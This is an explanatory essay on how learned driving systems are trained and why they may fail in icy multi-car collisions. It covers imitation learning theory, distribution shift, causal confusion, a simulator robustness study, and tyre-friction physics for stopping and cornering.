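# Self-driving cars in snow and multi-car collisions, and the limits of learned control

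## How self-driving cars learn to drive, and the argument against relying on it

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and watching of the road. Most of that software is now a learned driving system, in which models fitted to data do some or all of the perceiving, predicting and planning. Engineers record a lot of driving, simulate even more, and adjust the models until they drive well enough. This method has produced taxis that carry passengers without a human driver. But a model fitted to ordinary driving may behave badly in very unusual conditions, such as a chain collision on an icy road.

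Suppose a driverless car is doing 100 km/h through blowing snow. It comes over a rise, and a hundred metres ahead several crashed vehicles lie across the icy road. A lorry has jack-knifed over two lanes, one car is still sliding, a driver has got out and is standing on the road, and more traffic is coming up from behind. At this speed, the car will reach the crash in under four seconds.

### From sensors to steering

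*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of driving architectures, describes the older way of building a self-driving car, which divides the work among modules that run in order. Perception comes first. It turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position and a velocity, and marks where the car can drive. In the snow, it has to pick out a white trailer against a white background. Prediction then forecasts where each object, including the sliding car and the man on foot, will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the self-driving car's path, perhaps braking hard and moving towards the shoulder. Control turns that path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

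Each module depends on the output of the one before it. If the perception module fails to detect the trailer, the prediction module can't forecast its movement, and the planning module may send the car straight at it. Even if these three modules get the scene right, the car leaves its path on a slippery road when the control module is set for dry-road grip.

Engineers value the modular design because they can find the part that failed and replace it alone. Its weakness is that the parts may not work well together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, explains that engineers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with planning, and that prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. In end-to-end driving, engineers respond to this problem by training the whole chain together for the quality of the final driving. In its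 purest form, a single neural network takes in raw sensor data, such as images of the snow and the wreckage, and outputs a path or steering commands, without producing a list of vehicles that anyone could inspect.

The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely, and many systems described that way keep a good deal of internal structure. Tesla and Wayve are the usual examples of the trend. Tesla scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained why in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said explicit modules were much easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve trains one model for the entire driving task and argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities and conditions, a claim directly relevant to winter driving. Waymo, the robotaxi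 company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that is trained end to end but also outputs explicit objects and road features, which other software can then check.

### Copying drivers and learning by trial

Two methods of training dominate end-to-end work, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). In imitation learning, engineers train the model to reproduce the actions of expert drivers. The data are N pairs, each consisting of what the sensors registered (o) and what the driver did (a). Training adjusts the model π to make the average mismatch small:

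(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the driver's. One early system of this type, conditional imitation learning, maps a camera image, some measurements from the car and a high-level command directly to an action. The training data includes the driver's actions but not the reasons for them. For example, if an expert slowed down before the rise because she suspected ice, the recording doesn't include her suspicion. The data is also limited to situations the expert encountered while recording.

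Reinforcement learning trains a model without an expert to imitate. The model acts, a scoring rule assigns rewards and penalties, and training raises the total reward the model can expect. Early attempts go badly, so this happens mostly in simulation. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions determine what it encounters next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, where the other cars carry on regardless of what you do. A simulated car can crash on ice repeatedly without hurting anyone, but the model learns from the simulator's version of ice, so if the simulated tyres grip too well, the scoring rule will reward braking that would be too late on a real road.

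In practice, developers combine several sources of training data. Waymo once relied heavily on manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual data. Its Critic software flags poor driving in those driverless miles, and engineers generate better alternatives to use in training. In announcing a new generative simulator, Waymo (2026) also reported billions of miles of driving in virtual worlds, with complex situations that its cars have yet to meet on public roads.

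### Who is driving, and where

In the snow scene, the level of automation determines how much depends on the software. The standard scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, but in each case a person supervises and remains the driver. A Level 3 system drives the car itself under stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If the trip cannot continue, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop, for example on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. Level 5 is the same without limits on place or weather.

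In an SAE International example of Level 3 that resembles the scene on the rise, a system designed for motorway traffic jams encounters a crash and prompts the person to drive around it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists a snowstorm as another reason for such a request. SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, which is enough time in a slow traffic jam, but in the snow scene the person would take control at about the moment of impact.

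The operational design domain (ODD) of a Level 1 to 4 system is the set of conditions it was designed for, including roads, weather and speeds. A company might restrict its cars to mapped city streets, below a certain speed, when there is no snow. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor these limits and refuse to operate beyond them. It also concedes that weather can change quickly mid-trip and that a passing change need not count as leaving the ODD. SAE leaves the system to determine when a change is serious enough to act on, so in a snow squall the software has to estimate whether it is still within its ODD.

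Even a Level 5 car is only expected to drive in conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage. SAE lists a "white-out snow storm" and "glare ice" among the conditions in which such a car might have to pull over and wait.

In *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Neumeister and Pape (2019) tested Level 2 cars in artificial rain, snow and ice on test tracks and found large inconsistencies between vehicles. They also found that nobody had settled who should determine whether the weather was within a car's ODD. Those cars are now old, and the software has changed a great deal. But the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo, which opened its Denver service in September 2026, was still testing in snow two months later.

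### What the data contain

An operational design domain (ODD) is a designer's statement of where a car should work. The training distribution is the range of situations in the car's training data and how often each occurs. The two can differ. For example, a company could include snow in the ODD of a car whose training data contain very little of it.

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is extremely unlikely under the training distribution or absent from it. Suppose one in a million recorded examples shows an icy pileup (a chain collision in which vehicles keep arriving and striking those already there), and the model's error on these examples is a hundred times its usual error. They would add only about 0.01% to the average error that training tries to reduce, so the model could handle pileups terribly and still look excellent on average. Engineers can counter this by repeating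 the rare examples or giving them more weight. If the data contain no icy pileups, they have no such examples to use, and the model's behavior in a pileup will depend on how it fits other situations, which may or may not produce a sensible response.

A recording of an icy pileup captures one arrangement of vehicles on one patch of ice, and replaying it ten thousand times adds no others. Knowledge can also come from outside the driving data, however. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text from far beyond the road. It gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lanes beside it may be physically clear but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. This answers the objection that a car can draw only on what its makers recorded, but the answer is only partial for a pileup in snow, because Waymo also reports that such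 models are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, poor at spatial awareness.

Saying that a winter crash is "new" to a car runs together at least four things that can go wrong in different modules.

The first is changed appearance. Snow hides lane markings, whitens vehicles and moves the visible edge of the road. Mark Schmelzle, an engineer with the shuttle company May Mobility, told The Minnesota Star Tribune for *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) that snowbanks don't keep the same edges all year as buildings do. When he takes over from the software, it is usually because the vehicle cannot determine its exact position.

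When the dynamics change, a car can respond differently even though the scene may look familiar. Black ice can look like wet asphalt, but brake pressure that would stop the car on a dry road leaves it sliding on ice because the friction coefficient μ (the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on the road, divided by the weight it carries) is lower. Engineers call this a dynamics shift. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, was referring to it when he told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo needed to learn the physics of how driving inputs act on different kinds of snow.

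Other road users can change their behaviour too. A prediction module trained on millions of cars that kept to their lanes will reasonably predict that the next one will do the same. But a car on ice may slide sideways whichever way its front wheels point, and its driver's intentions no longer explain where it goes. After a collision, people get out of their cars and walk where pedestrians don't normally walk.

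Finally, familiar elements can turn up in an unfamiliar combination. The data may include thousands of lorries, stationary cars, snowy roads and people on foot, but no lorry lying across a snowy road with people walking around it. Unfamiliar combinations can also cause trouble on roads without ice. In November 2026 California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo was already familiar with patrol cars and lane closures, and had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. These incidents may be an example of the problem, but the reports do not establish that unfamiliarity was the cause.

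The pileup beyond the rise involves all four at once.

### The argument in five premises

In purely statistical control, every decision comes from a model fitted to data, and no separately stated physical law or rule can override it. The argument against relying on it in an icy multi-car collision is as follows.

1. A learned controller is dependable only in situations like those in its training data.
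2. An icy multi-car collision differs from those situations in ways that matter for control.
3. Such events are too rare for more data to close the gap.
4. The car cannot reliably recognise that it is in one.
5. No default action is safe there.

Therefore purely statistical control is unreliable in such events.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the controller is not currently dependable in the collision. A developer could reply that next year's data will contain enough icy pileups, including simulated ones. Premise 3 is meant to rule out this reply.

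The developer has another. The car does not have to drive skilfully through the wreckage if it can notice that it is out of its depth and do something harmless instead, such as stopping. This exit needs two things, recognition and a safe default, and it fails if either is missing. A car that notices the danger but has nowhere safe to go is little better off. The same holds for a car that could have stopped safely but drives on because nothing seemed amiss. So the argument does not need both of its last two premises. It needs the first three and either premise 4 or premise 5:

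1 and 2 and 3 and (4 or 5) → conclusion

This makes the argument harder to refute than one that depends on all five premises. An engineer who builds an excellent detector of unfamiliar situations has refuted premise 4, but the conclusion stands until someone also shows what the car should do when the detector fires. That is a fair question on the icy road, since a car that stops behind the wreckage may be hit by the traffic following it.

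Snow is easier to recognise than a pileup, so a company can slow its cars down, or keep them parked, whenever snow falls. A Waymo spokesman told Smart Cities Dive in 2025 that the company would pause operations in weather beyond the scope of its technology. Such precautions reduce how often a car gets past the rise, but they don't change the argument about what happens there.

In premise 1, "like" has to mean "similar in the respects that matter for control". If it meant "nearly identical to", the premise would be false, because every journey differs somehow from the training data, and driverless cars cope daily with streets, vehicles and pedestrians that no recording contains. Premise 2 must use the word in the same sense, or the conclusion does not follow. Jeremy Bos, an engineer at Michigan Technological University, said of driverless cars in The Minnesota Star Tribune that "the one thing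 they don't do is adapt to new situations", though he also thinks they are safer than people in many circumstances. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's work on weather, took the other side, telling the newspaper that the same software that drives in foggy San Francisco would drive in snowy Minneapolis. Neither remark is a measurement, and Chen added that Waymo still had to validate its system over the winter.

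"Unreliable" here means that people can't depend on a learned controller in these situations. That conclusion would hold even if the controller did somewhat better than the average person. Human drivers also cause pileups on ice, and SAE's definition of Level 5 allows for conditions they can't handle.

The main limit on the conclusion is that it covers only "purely statistical" systems, and few deployed systems fit that description. Waymo's cars have a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can reject it. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies going furthest towards end-to-end systems, and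 notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Cars at any level of automation may also have anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, which intervene briefly whether a person or software is driving.

The argument applies to purely statistical systems, whether they are modular or end-to-end. A modular car is purely statistical if every module is learned and nothing can overrule them. An end-to-end network that a fixed rule can override is a hybrid controller, and the argument as it stands does not apply to it. The distinction is not sharp even for Waymo's cars, because the company describes its checking layer as partly learned. A fixed limit on braking or cornering also protects the car only if it is right for the road surface, and on ice the car has to find out what the right limit is.

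## Why good performance in training need not carry over to new conditions

The argument's first premise is that a learned controller is dependable only in situations like those in its training data. Developers usually have good evidence that their models work on ordinary roads, because they test them on driving data they held back from training. Which other conditions that evidence applies to depends on where the test cases came from.

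### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a model decides from a camera image whether a car should start braking. An engineer tests it on 10,000 images it has not seen and finds that 1% of its decisions are wrong. If the images were drawn independently and at random from the same driving that the model will meet in use, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between this measured error rate and the true one. With 95% confidence, the difference is at most √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)), or about 1.4 percentage points. This bound holds even for a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

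But it holds only for the distribution that supplied the images. A random sample resembles the pool it came from, and ten thousand images of dry roads are not a sample of icy ones. Two models could make identical decisions on every dry road and opposite decisions on ice, and no test on dry roads would tell them apart. (Consecutive video frames are not independent either, so 10,000 frames from a few trips are worth far fewer than 10,000 separate cases.)

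Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what an engineer can still guarantee after a change of conditions. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. For a yes-or-no decision like the one about braking, they proved that every model h in a given class satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

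apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the engineer collects more images. Here S is dry roads and T is icy ones.

The term ε_S(h) is the error rate on dry roads, 1% in the example.

The distance d(S, T) is based on how often two models disagree on dry-road images compared with icy ones. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of models in the class, is ½d, which therefore lies between 0 and 1. Engineers can estimate d from the images without knowing the right decision for any of them. A closely related distance is simpler to estimate. Engineers train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, and the better it does, the greater the distance.

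The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on dry and icy roads that any single model can achieve. If that sum is high, training on dry roads can't be expected to produce a model that drives well on ice.

Snow and black ice affect the last two terms in opposite ways. A snow-covered road looks very different from a bare one, so d is large, but for a car moving at walking pace the right decisions may be nearly the same on both, so λ may be small. Black ice can look just like wet asphalt, which makes d close to zero, but the car has to start braking much earlier on ice. Suppose that for 20% of images the right decision is "brake now" on ice and "not yet" on asphalt. A model that receives only the image gives the same answer on both surfaces and is wrong on one of them, so λ is at least 0.2, regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data. Adding an input that varies with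 grip, such as how much the wheels slip under light braking, could lower λ.

In a first version of their bound, Ben-David and colleagues gave the difference between the right answers in the source and in the target its own term, which they expected to be small. Their examples were spam filters and the classification of product reviews, where words of praise mostly keep their meaning from one product to another. On ice, that difference is the main problem and the hardest part of the bound to measure, because an engineer who wants to estimate λ needs icy examples labelled with the right decisions. Even a few of these can help a lot, however, because Ben-David and colleagues also showed that the distance and λ matter less as training gives more weight to labelled examples from the target.

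The model's error on icy images can be low even when the bound is high. For example, if the error on dry roads is 0.01, ½d is 0.95 and λ is 0.1, the bound is 1.06. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing, and the model may still be right about 90% of icy images.

### How small errors grow over a trip

Driving is a series of decisions, and each one changes what the model sees next. If a model trained to imitate an expert driver steers slightly wide, its next image comes from nearer the kerb, where the expert seldom drove. The model can therefore cause its own distribution shift, even on a dry road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the trip.

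Let a trip have T steps, where T now stands for time rather than the target. Each step carries a penalty from 0, for faultless driving, to 1, for the worst possible driving. In situations that the expert reaches, the model disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step.

1. As long as the model has matched the expert at every step, it is in a situation that the expert would also have reached, so its error rate is the one that engineers measured on the expert's driving.
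2. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by a given step is no more than the sum of the chances at each step so far, and therefore no more than Tε.
3. After a mistake the car may be somewhere the expert never went. The measured error rate no longer applies there, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step.
4. The expected extra cost is then at most Tε at each step. Over T steps it is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

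If a mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the total would be Tε.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the quadratic bound is 10 and the linear bound is 0.1. Both are limits on the average total penalty per trip, on a scale where the worst possible trip scores 100, and not probabilities or crash counts. The average would be 10 if one trip in ten went wrong at the first step and stayed wrong to the end, and 0.1 if one step in every ten trips were entirely bad. The bound of 10 is a little pessimistic because mistakes usually come later than the first step, and with a constant error rate the sum is nearer 5. That sum still grows with the square of the number of steps, and in some problems the actual penalty does too.

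*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses the third step with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train a model on the expert's driving. They then let the model drive, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each. They add those answers to the data, train a new model on everything collected so far, and repeat. At the end, they keep the model that performs best in validation. If the model tends to drift towards the kerb, the data soon contain many examples of how to steer away from it.

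After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. In the example, setting u to 1 gives a bound of 0.1, ignoring the constant. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is again 10.

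Winter driving can come close to that worst case. On a dry road, a small steering error does little harm if a competent driver corrects it at once. On ice, one hard jab at the brakes can start a slide that even an expert cannot stop, so u may approach the number of steps left in the trip. DAgger's linear growth depends on being able to recover from errors, which may be impossible on ice.

DAgger also requires letting a half-trained model drive, which would be too dangerous in traffic on an icy motorway but is possible in simulation. Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a related method in *VISTA 2.0*. They started simulated cars off-centre or pointing the wrong way, and a controller with full knowledge of the simulator's state supplied the correct steering. The resulting models were more robust on a full-size car than models trained only on real recordings.

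### Two theorems that seem to conflict

For over a decade, researchers thought the quadratic penalty was unavoidable when learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it can disappear with ordinary imitation that uses the logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the expert's actual choice.

The simplest case is an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a candidate model would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction p of trips. Its chance of matching the expert on all n recorded trips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny once n is well above 1/p. With |Π| candidates, any that matches every recording departs from the expert in at most roughly log|Π|/n of trips. If the total reward for a trip ranges from 0 to R, the expected loss is at most about R·log|Π|/n, whatever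 the length of the trip.

This result requires the class of models to include one that reproduces the expert's behaviour. The same model must act at every step, so that each recorded trip supplies many examples of one rule. With a separate model for each step, the loss again grows with the square of the trip's length. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If every step carries its own reward, that range grows with the trip and so does the loss, though only linearly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the gap between model and expert did not widen on longer tasks.

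A year later, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gave a much less encouraging result for actions that vary smoothly, as a steering angle does. The paper considers systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert at the controls. Even for such systems, it constructs tasks on which a smooth, deterministic model can imitate the recordings with a small error but make a larger error in use. The ratio of the two errors grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, up to a constant and a cap, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, though the ratio may reach the cap sooner.

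The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own vehicle and expert, and gives the learner too few recordings to determine which world it is in. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own vehicle but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would imitate the expert poorly. Any compromise the learner settles on destabilises one of the two vehicles. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands produced larger errors at first than the learned models did, but those errors did not build up, and doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned model.

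The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a model can learn. The result from Foster and colleagues requires a model that usually picks exactly the expert's action. This is feasible when the options are "brake" and "don't brake", but not when the model chooses a steering angle, because 2.01 degrees doesn't match an expert's 2.00. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner's average error falls to 1/n after n samples while its expected rate of exact matches stays at zero. Engineers can make exact matching possible again by rounding all angles to a short list of values, but the rounding error may then grow exponentially.

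The exponential result holds only if the learner does not know how the vehicle responds to commands, since otherwise it could restrict itself to models that keep the vehicle stable. The model must also be simple and smooth. In the simulation, diffusion models, which generate actions by a more complicated random process, did better than plain imitation, and committing to four or eight actions at a time did better still. Even plain imitation avoids exponential growth in error if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A follow-up paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), examines two of these remedies. The theorem also concerns the worst case. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, errors did not grow exponentially for a walking robot, although its actions were also continuous.

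Neither paper settles whether real driving is one of the bad cases. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the vehicle may be unstable, no method that learns only from an expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. A car that has begun to spin seems closer to that description than a car on dry asphalt. Both papers also assume that the vehicle responds in use just as it did in the recordings. A sudden loss of grip breaks that assumption, so the optimistic theorem does not cover a car that learned on dry roads and is now on ice.

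### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can also match an expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Engineers train one model on images that include the dashboard and another on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both do well on the recordings. On the road, the model trained without the dashboard brakes for a pedestrian, but the other brakes only if the indicator is already lit, which never happens because nobody else is pressing the pedal. The light is an effect of braking, but the two always go together in the recordings, so the model can use the light to predict the braking. Held-out recordings have the same pattern, so testing on them can't expose the mistake.

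Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. An unusual symptom is that extra information can make driving worse. de Haan and colleagues report results from an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, where one model received the car's recent path and another did not. The model with the history was better at predicting driving data held out from training. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had about twice as many collisions, though these varied widely between runs.

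*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of the problem, in which the misleading cue is the driver's previous action. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a model that repeats the last action scores well on recordings. It does worst when the action has to change, for example when a car travelling at a steady 100 km/h comes over a rise and there is wreckage on the road ahead.

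Amini and colleagues found a similar fault with event cameras, which register changes in brightness. When a car turns, the whole scene moves across the sensor, and a model can infer the steering from that movement without using the road. Such a model performed well on recordings but failed badly in a closed-loop test. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also describes low error on recorded data combined with poor driving as typical of causally confused models.

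Most remedies involve some kind of experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained a network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert about selected situations. Amini and colleagues made the simulated car take arbitrary turns, so that the movement of the scene no longer predicted the right steering. More recently, *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people look to keep a model's attention on what matters.

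A model that receives only camera images cannot distinguish black ice from wet asphalt. The obvious fix is to add the car's recent motion, which shows how the tyres are responding, but this kind of input also encourages a model to copy its own last action. Engineers can still use it, but they cannot tell from good scores on recorded driving whether the model has learned to sense grip or only to repeat its last action.

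### An experiment with five changes of conditions

Theory does not determine how much performance real models lose. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured this loss by changing driving conditions one, two and three at a time. They varied five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Their main training set came from a single combination, a rural road on a dry summer day with cars. They ran closed-loop tests in the VISTA simulator of Amini and colleagues, with 100 episodes for each new environment. Each episode lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, a little under seven seconds, and the car succeeded if it reached the end without a failure such as leaving the road.

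Some of the models learned everything from the driving data. These included a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network (the older standard design for images), and a vision transformer (a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to each other). Two other models received the last 16 frames instead of one. In the remaining models, a small transformer controlled the car using the output of a foundation model, a large network that others had already trained on a vast and varied collection of images. Mallak and Maalouf used three foundation models, DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, and left them unchanged.

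The average success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Driving model | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Transformer alone | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Convolutional network alone | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
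| Transformer alone, 16 frames | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Convolutional network with memory, 16 frames | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 |

After three changes in conditions, every model with foundation-model features succeeded more than 85% of the time, while every model without them succeeded less than half the time. The plain transformer and the convolutional network had both scored 100% in the conditions they trained on, so a perfect score there was weak evidence of how they would perform in new ones. The extra frames did not help the transformer. This is consistent with the history problem that de Haan and colleagues describe, though Mallak and Maalouf did not test for causal confusion.

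Moving from country to town, or from day to night, lowered performance by about 31 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 for replacing cars with animals and about 7 for adding rain. The losses did not simply add up when changes were combined. Town and night together lowered performance slightly less than either alone, while moving from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81 points.

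The rise from two changes to three in the upper rows looks odd, but the detailed results for BLIP-2 help explain it. Its three-change average comes from only three environments: a snowy country road with animals (98.7%), a city at night with animals (86.0%) and a rainy city with animals (84.8%). Its one-change average includes its worst result, 60.6% in a city on a dry summer day. The table does not show that a third change makes driving easier, because the groups contain different roads.

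The better models were also slower. The plain transformer took about 17 milliseconds to produce a decision, the one with DINO features about 40 milliseconds, and the one with BLIP-2 features about 2.4 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 65 metres in 2.4 seconds, which is most of the distance to the wreckage in the snow scene.

The BLIP-2 model had trained only on summer roads, yet it succeeded in 99.1% of episodes on a snowy country road in winter. This is strong evidence against premise 1 only if the simulated snow was slippery.

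It probably wasn't. Amini and colleagues write that VISTA moves the car with a "continuous kinematic model", and the published source code from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the simulator, describes a simple "bicycle" model that works with position, heading, steering angle and speed. In the usual form of such a model, the heading changes at the rate

(v / L) · tan δ

where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the front wheels. The friction coefficient μ appears nowhere, so the car always goes where its wheels point. At 100 km/h, with axles 2.8 metres apart, turning the wheels by one degree produces a sideways acceleration of about half that of gravity. A real tyre needs a μ of about 0.5 to manage that, which dry asphalt provides and ice does not. The simulated car makes the turn on any surface.

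None of the five factors changes this vehicle model, so Mallak and Maalouf tested only changes in appearance and scenery. Their snow turns the landscape white but leaves the road with the same grip as in summer. They list the use of simulation among the study's limitations and call for tests in real driving. Evidence on changes in grip comes from separate experiments.

### What is left of the premise

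Even with that limitation, the study is strong evidence against a strict reading of premise 1. The small driving network had never trained on a snowy road, yet it followed one almost perfectly. Large models often do well on tasks and in settings nobody prepared them for, and bigger driving models may handle an even wider range of new conditions.

The foundation models had very likely seen snow in their own training images, so snow was probably not new to the system as a whole. If knowledge from outside the driving data can make a controller dependable in snow, the absence of snow from a company's driving logs doesn't prove that its cars will fail there. The range of situations similar to the training data is then much wider than the logs suggest, and its limits can't be determined from the logs alone.

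The objection is weaker when it comes to grip. A network can learn from photographs what an icy road looks like and from text that ice is slippery, which may be enough to make a car slow down in time. But it can't learn from either how hard the car can brake on a particular patch of road before the wheels lock. When two surfaces look the same but require different braking, a larger model that uses the same images is still limited by the same λ. It needs information from the car's wheels and motion sensors, and experience of what that information implies for its next command.

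So premise 1 is false if it means that learned controllers fail whenever conditions are new. But good results in training conditions are still not enough evidence to justify relying on a controller where the same input calls for a different action. A developer can provide that evidence by testing the car in those conditions and showing that it copes. This weaker premise is enough for the argument, which concludes only that people cannot depend on purely statistical control in an icy collision, not that the car will crash. The argument still needs premise 2, because the weaker premise applies to the collision only if ice and wreckage change which action is right, not just how the road looks.

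## How ice changes what the car can do

A car speeds up, slows down and turns by pushing against the road through its tyres. A tyre carrying a weight N can push with a force of at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. On bare ice, μ is roughly a tenth of its value on dry asphalt. This loss of grip is the easiest to check of the changes that premise 2 relies on.

### Stopping and turning

*A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation* (Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott, 1999) describes tests of cars for the US road safety agency NHTSA. The dry asphalt used in the tests had a nominal peak skid number of 90 and a nominal sliding skid number of 80. A skid number is the friction coefficient μ multiplied by 100. A tyre reaches the peak value while it is still turning, and the sliding value applies when it is locked.

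*Vehicle Traction Experiments on Snow and Ice* (Navin, Macnabb and Nicolletti, 1996) measured an average μ of 0.35 for a mid-size car braking on packed snow and 0.09 on bare ice at −6°C. For road-maintenance lorries, the averages were 0.23 and 0.06. A heavy application of grit improved braking on ice by about 30%, which would raise 0.09 to only about 0.12. A rough road surface under the ice doesn't help much either, because the shear strength of the snow or ice itself limits friction, according to a National Academies report. Ice tends to be more slippery near its melting point, so μ can be lower than 0.09.

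To stop a car of mass m travelling at speed v, the brakes have to remove its kinetic energy, ½mv². On a flat road the largest possible braking force is μmg, where g is 9.81 m/s², and over a distance d this force removes an energy of μmgd. Setting the two equal gives the shortest stopping distance:

d = v² / (2μg)

The mass cancels out. Halving the grip doubles the distance, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

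To follow a flat bend of radius r, the car needs a sideways force of mv²/r. This force cannot exceed μmg either, so the highest possible speed is

v = √(μgr)

| μ | Typical surface | Stopping distance from 25 m/s (90 km/h) | Highest speed in a bend of 100 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Dry asphalt | 40 m | 28 m/s (101 km/h) |
| 0.35 | Packed snow | 91 m | 19 m/s (67 km/h) |
| 0.2 | Between packed snow and ice | 159 m | 14 m/s (50 km/h) |
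| 0.1 | Ice | 319 m | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |

The distances leave out reaction time and assume that the brakes use all the available grip from start to finish.

In the snow scene, the car has 100 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Full braking would stop it in 49 metres on dry asphalt. On packed snow it needs 112 metres, so it hits the wreckage at about 33 km/h. On ice with a μ of 0.09 it needs 437 metres and hits at about 88 km/h. If the road beyond the rise falls by 5 metres in every 100, gravity cancels more than half of the braking force on ice, and the stopping distance grows to nearly a kilometre. The same slope adds about 3 metres on dry asphalt.

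On ice, the car cannot brake to a stop in time once the wreckage is in view. Even on a flat road, it would have to come over the rise at 48 km/h or less to do so. It therefore has to slow down before the rise, while the road ahead still looks clear.

### Braking and steering share the same grip

A tyre has a single limit for braking and steering combined. If Fx is the force along the car and Fy the force across it, then

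√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μN

Engineers call this limit the friction circle, because the forces a tyre can produce fill a circle of radius μN, the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre. Real tyres fit the circle only roughly. On packed snow, for example, Navin and colleagues measured friction coefficients of 0.38 sideways and 0.35 in braking.

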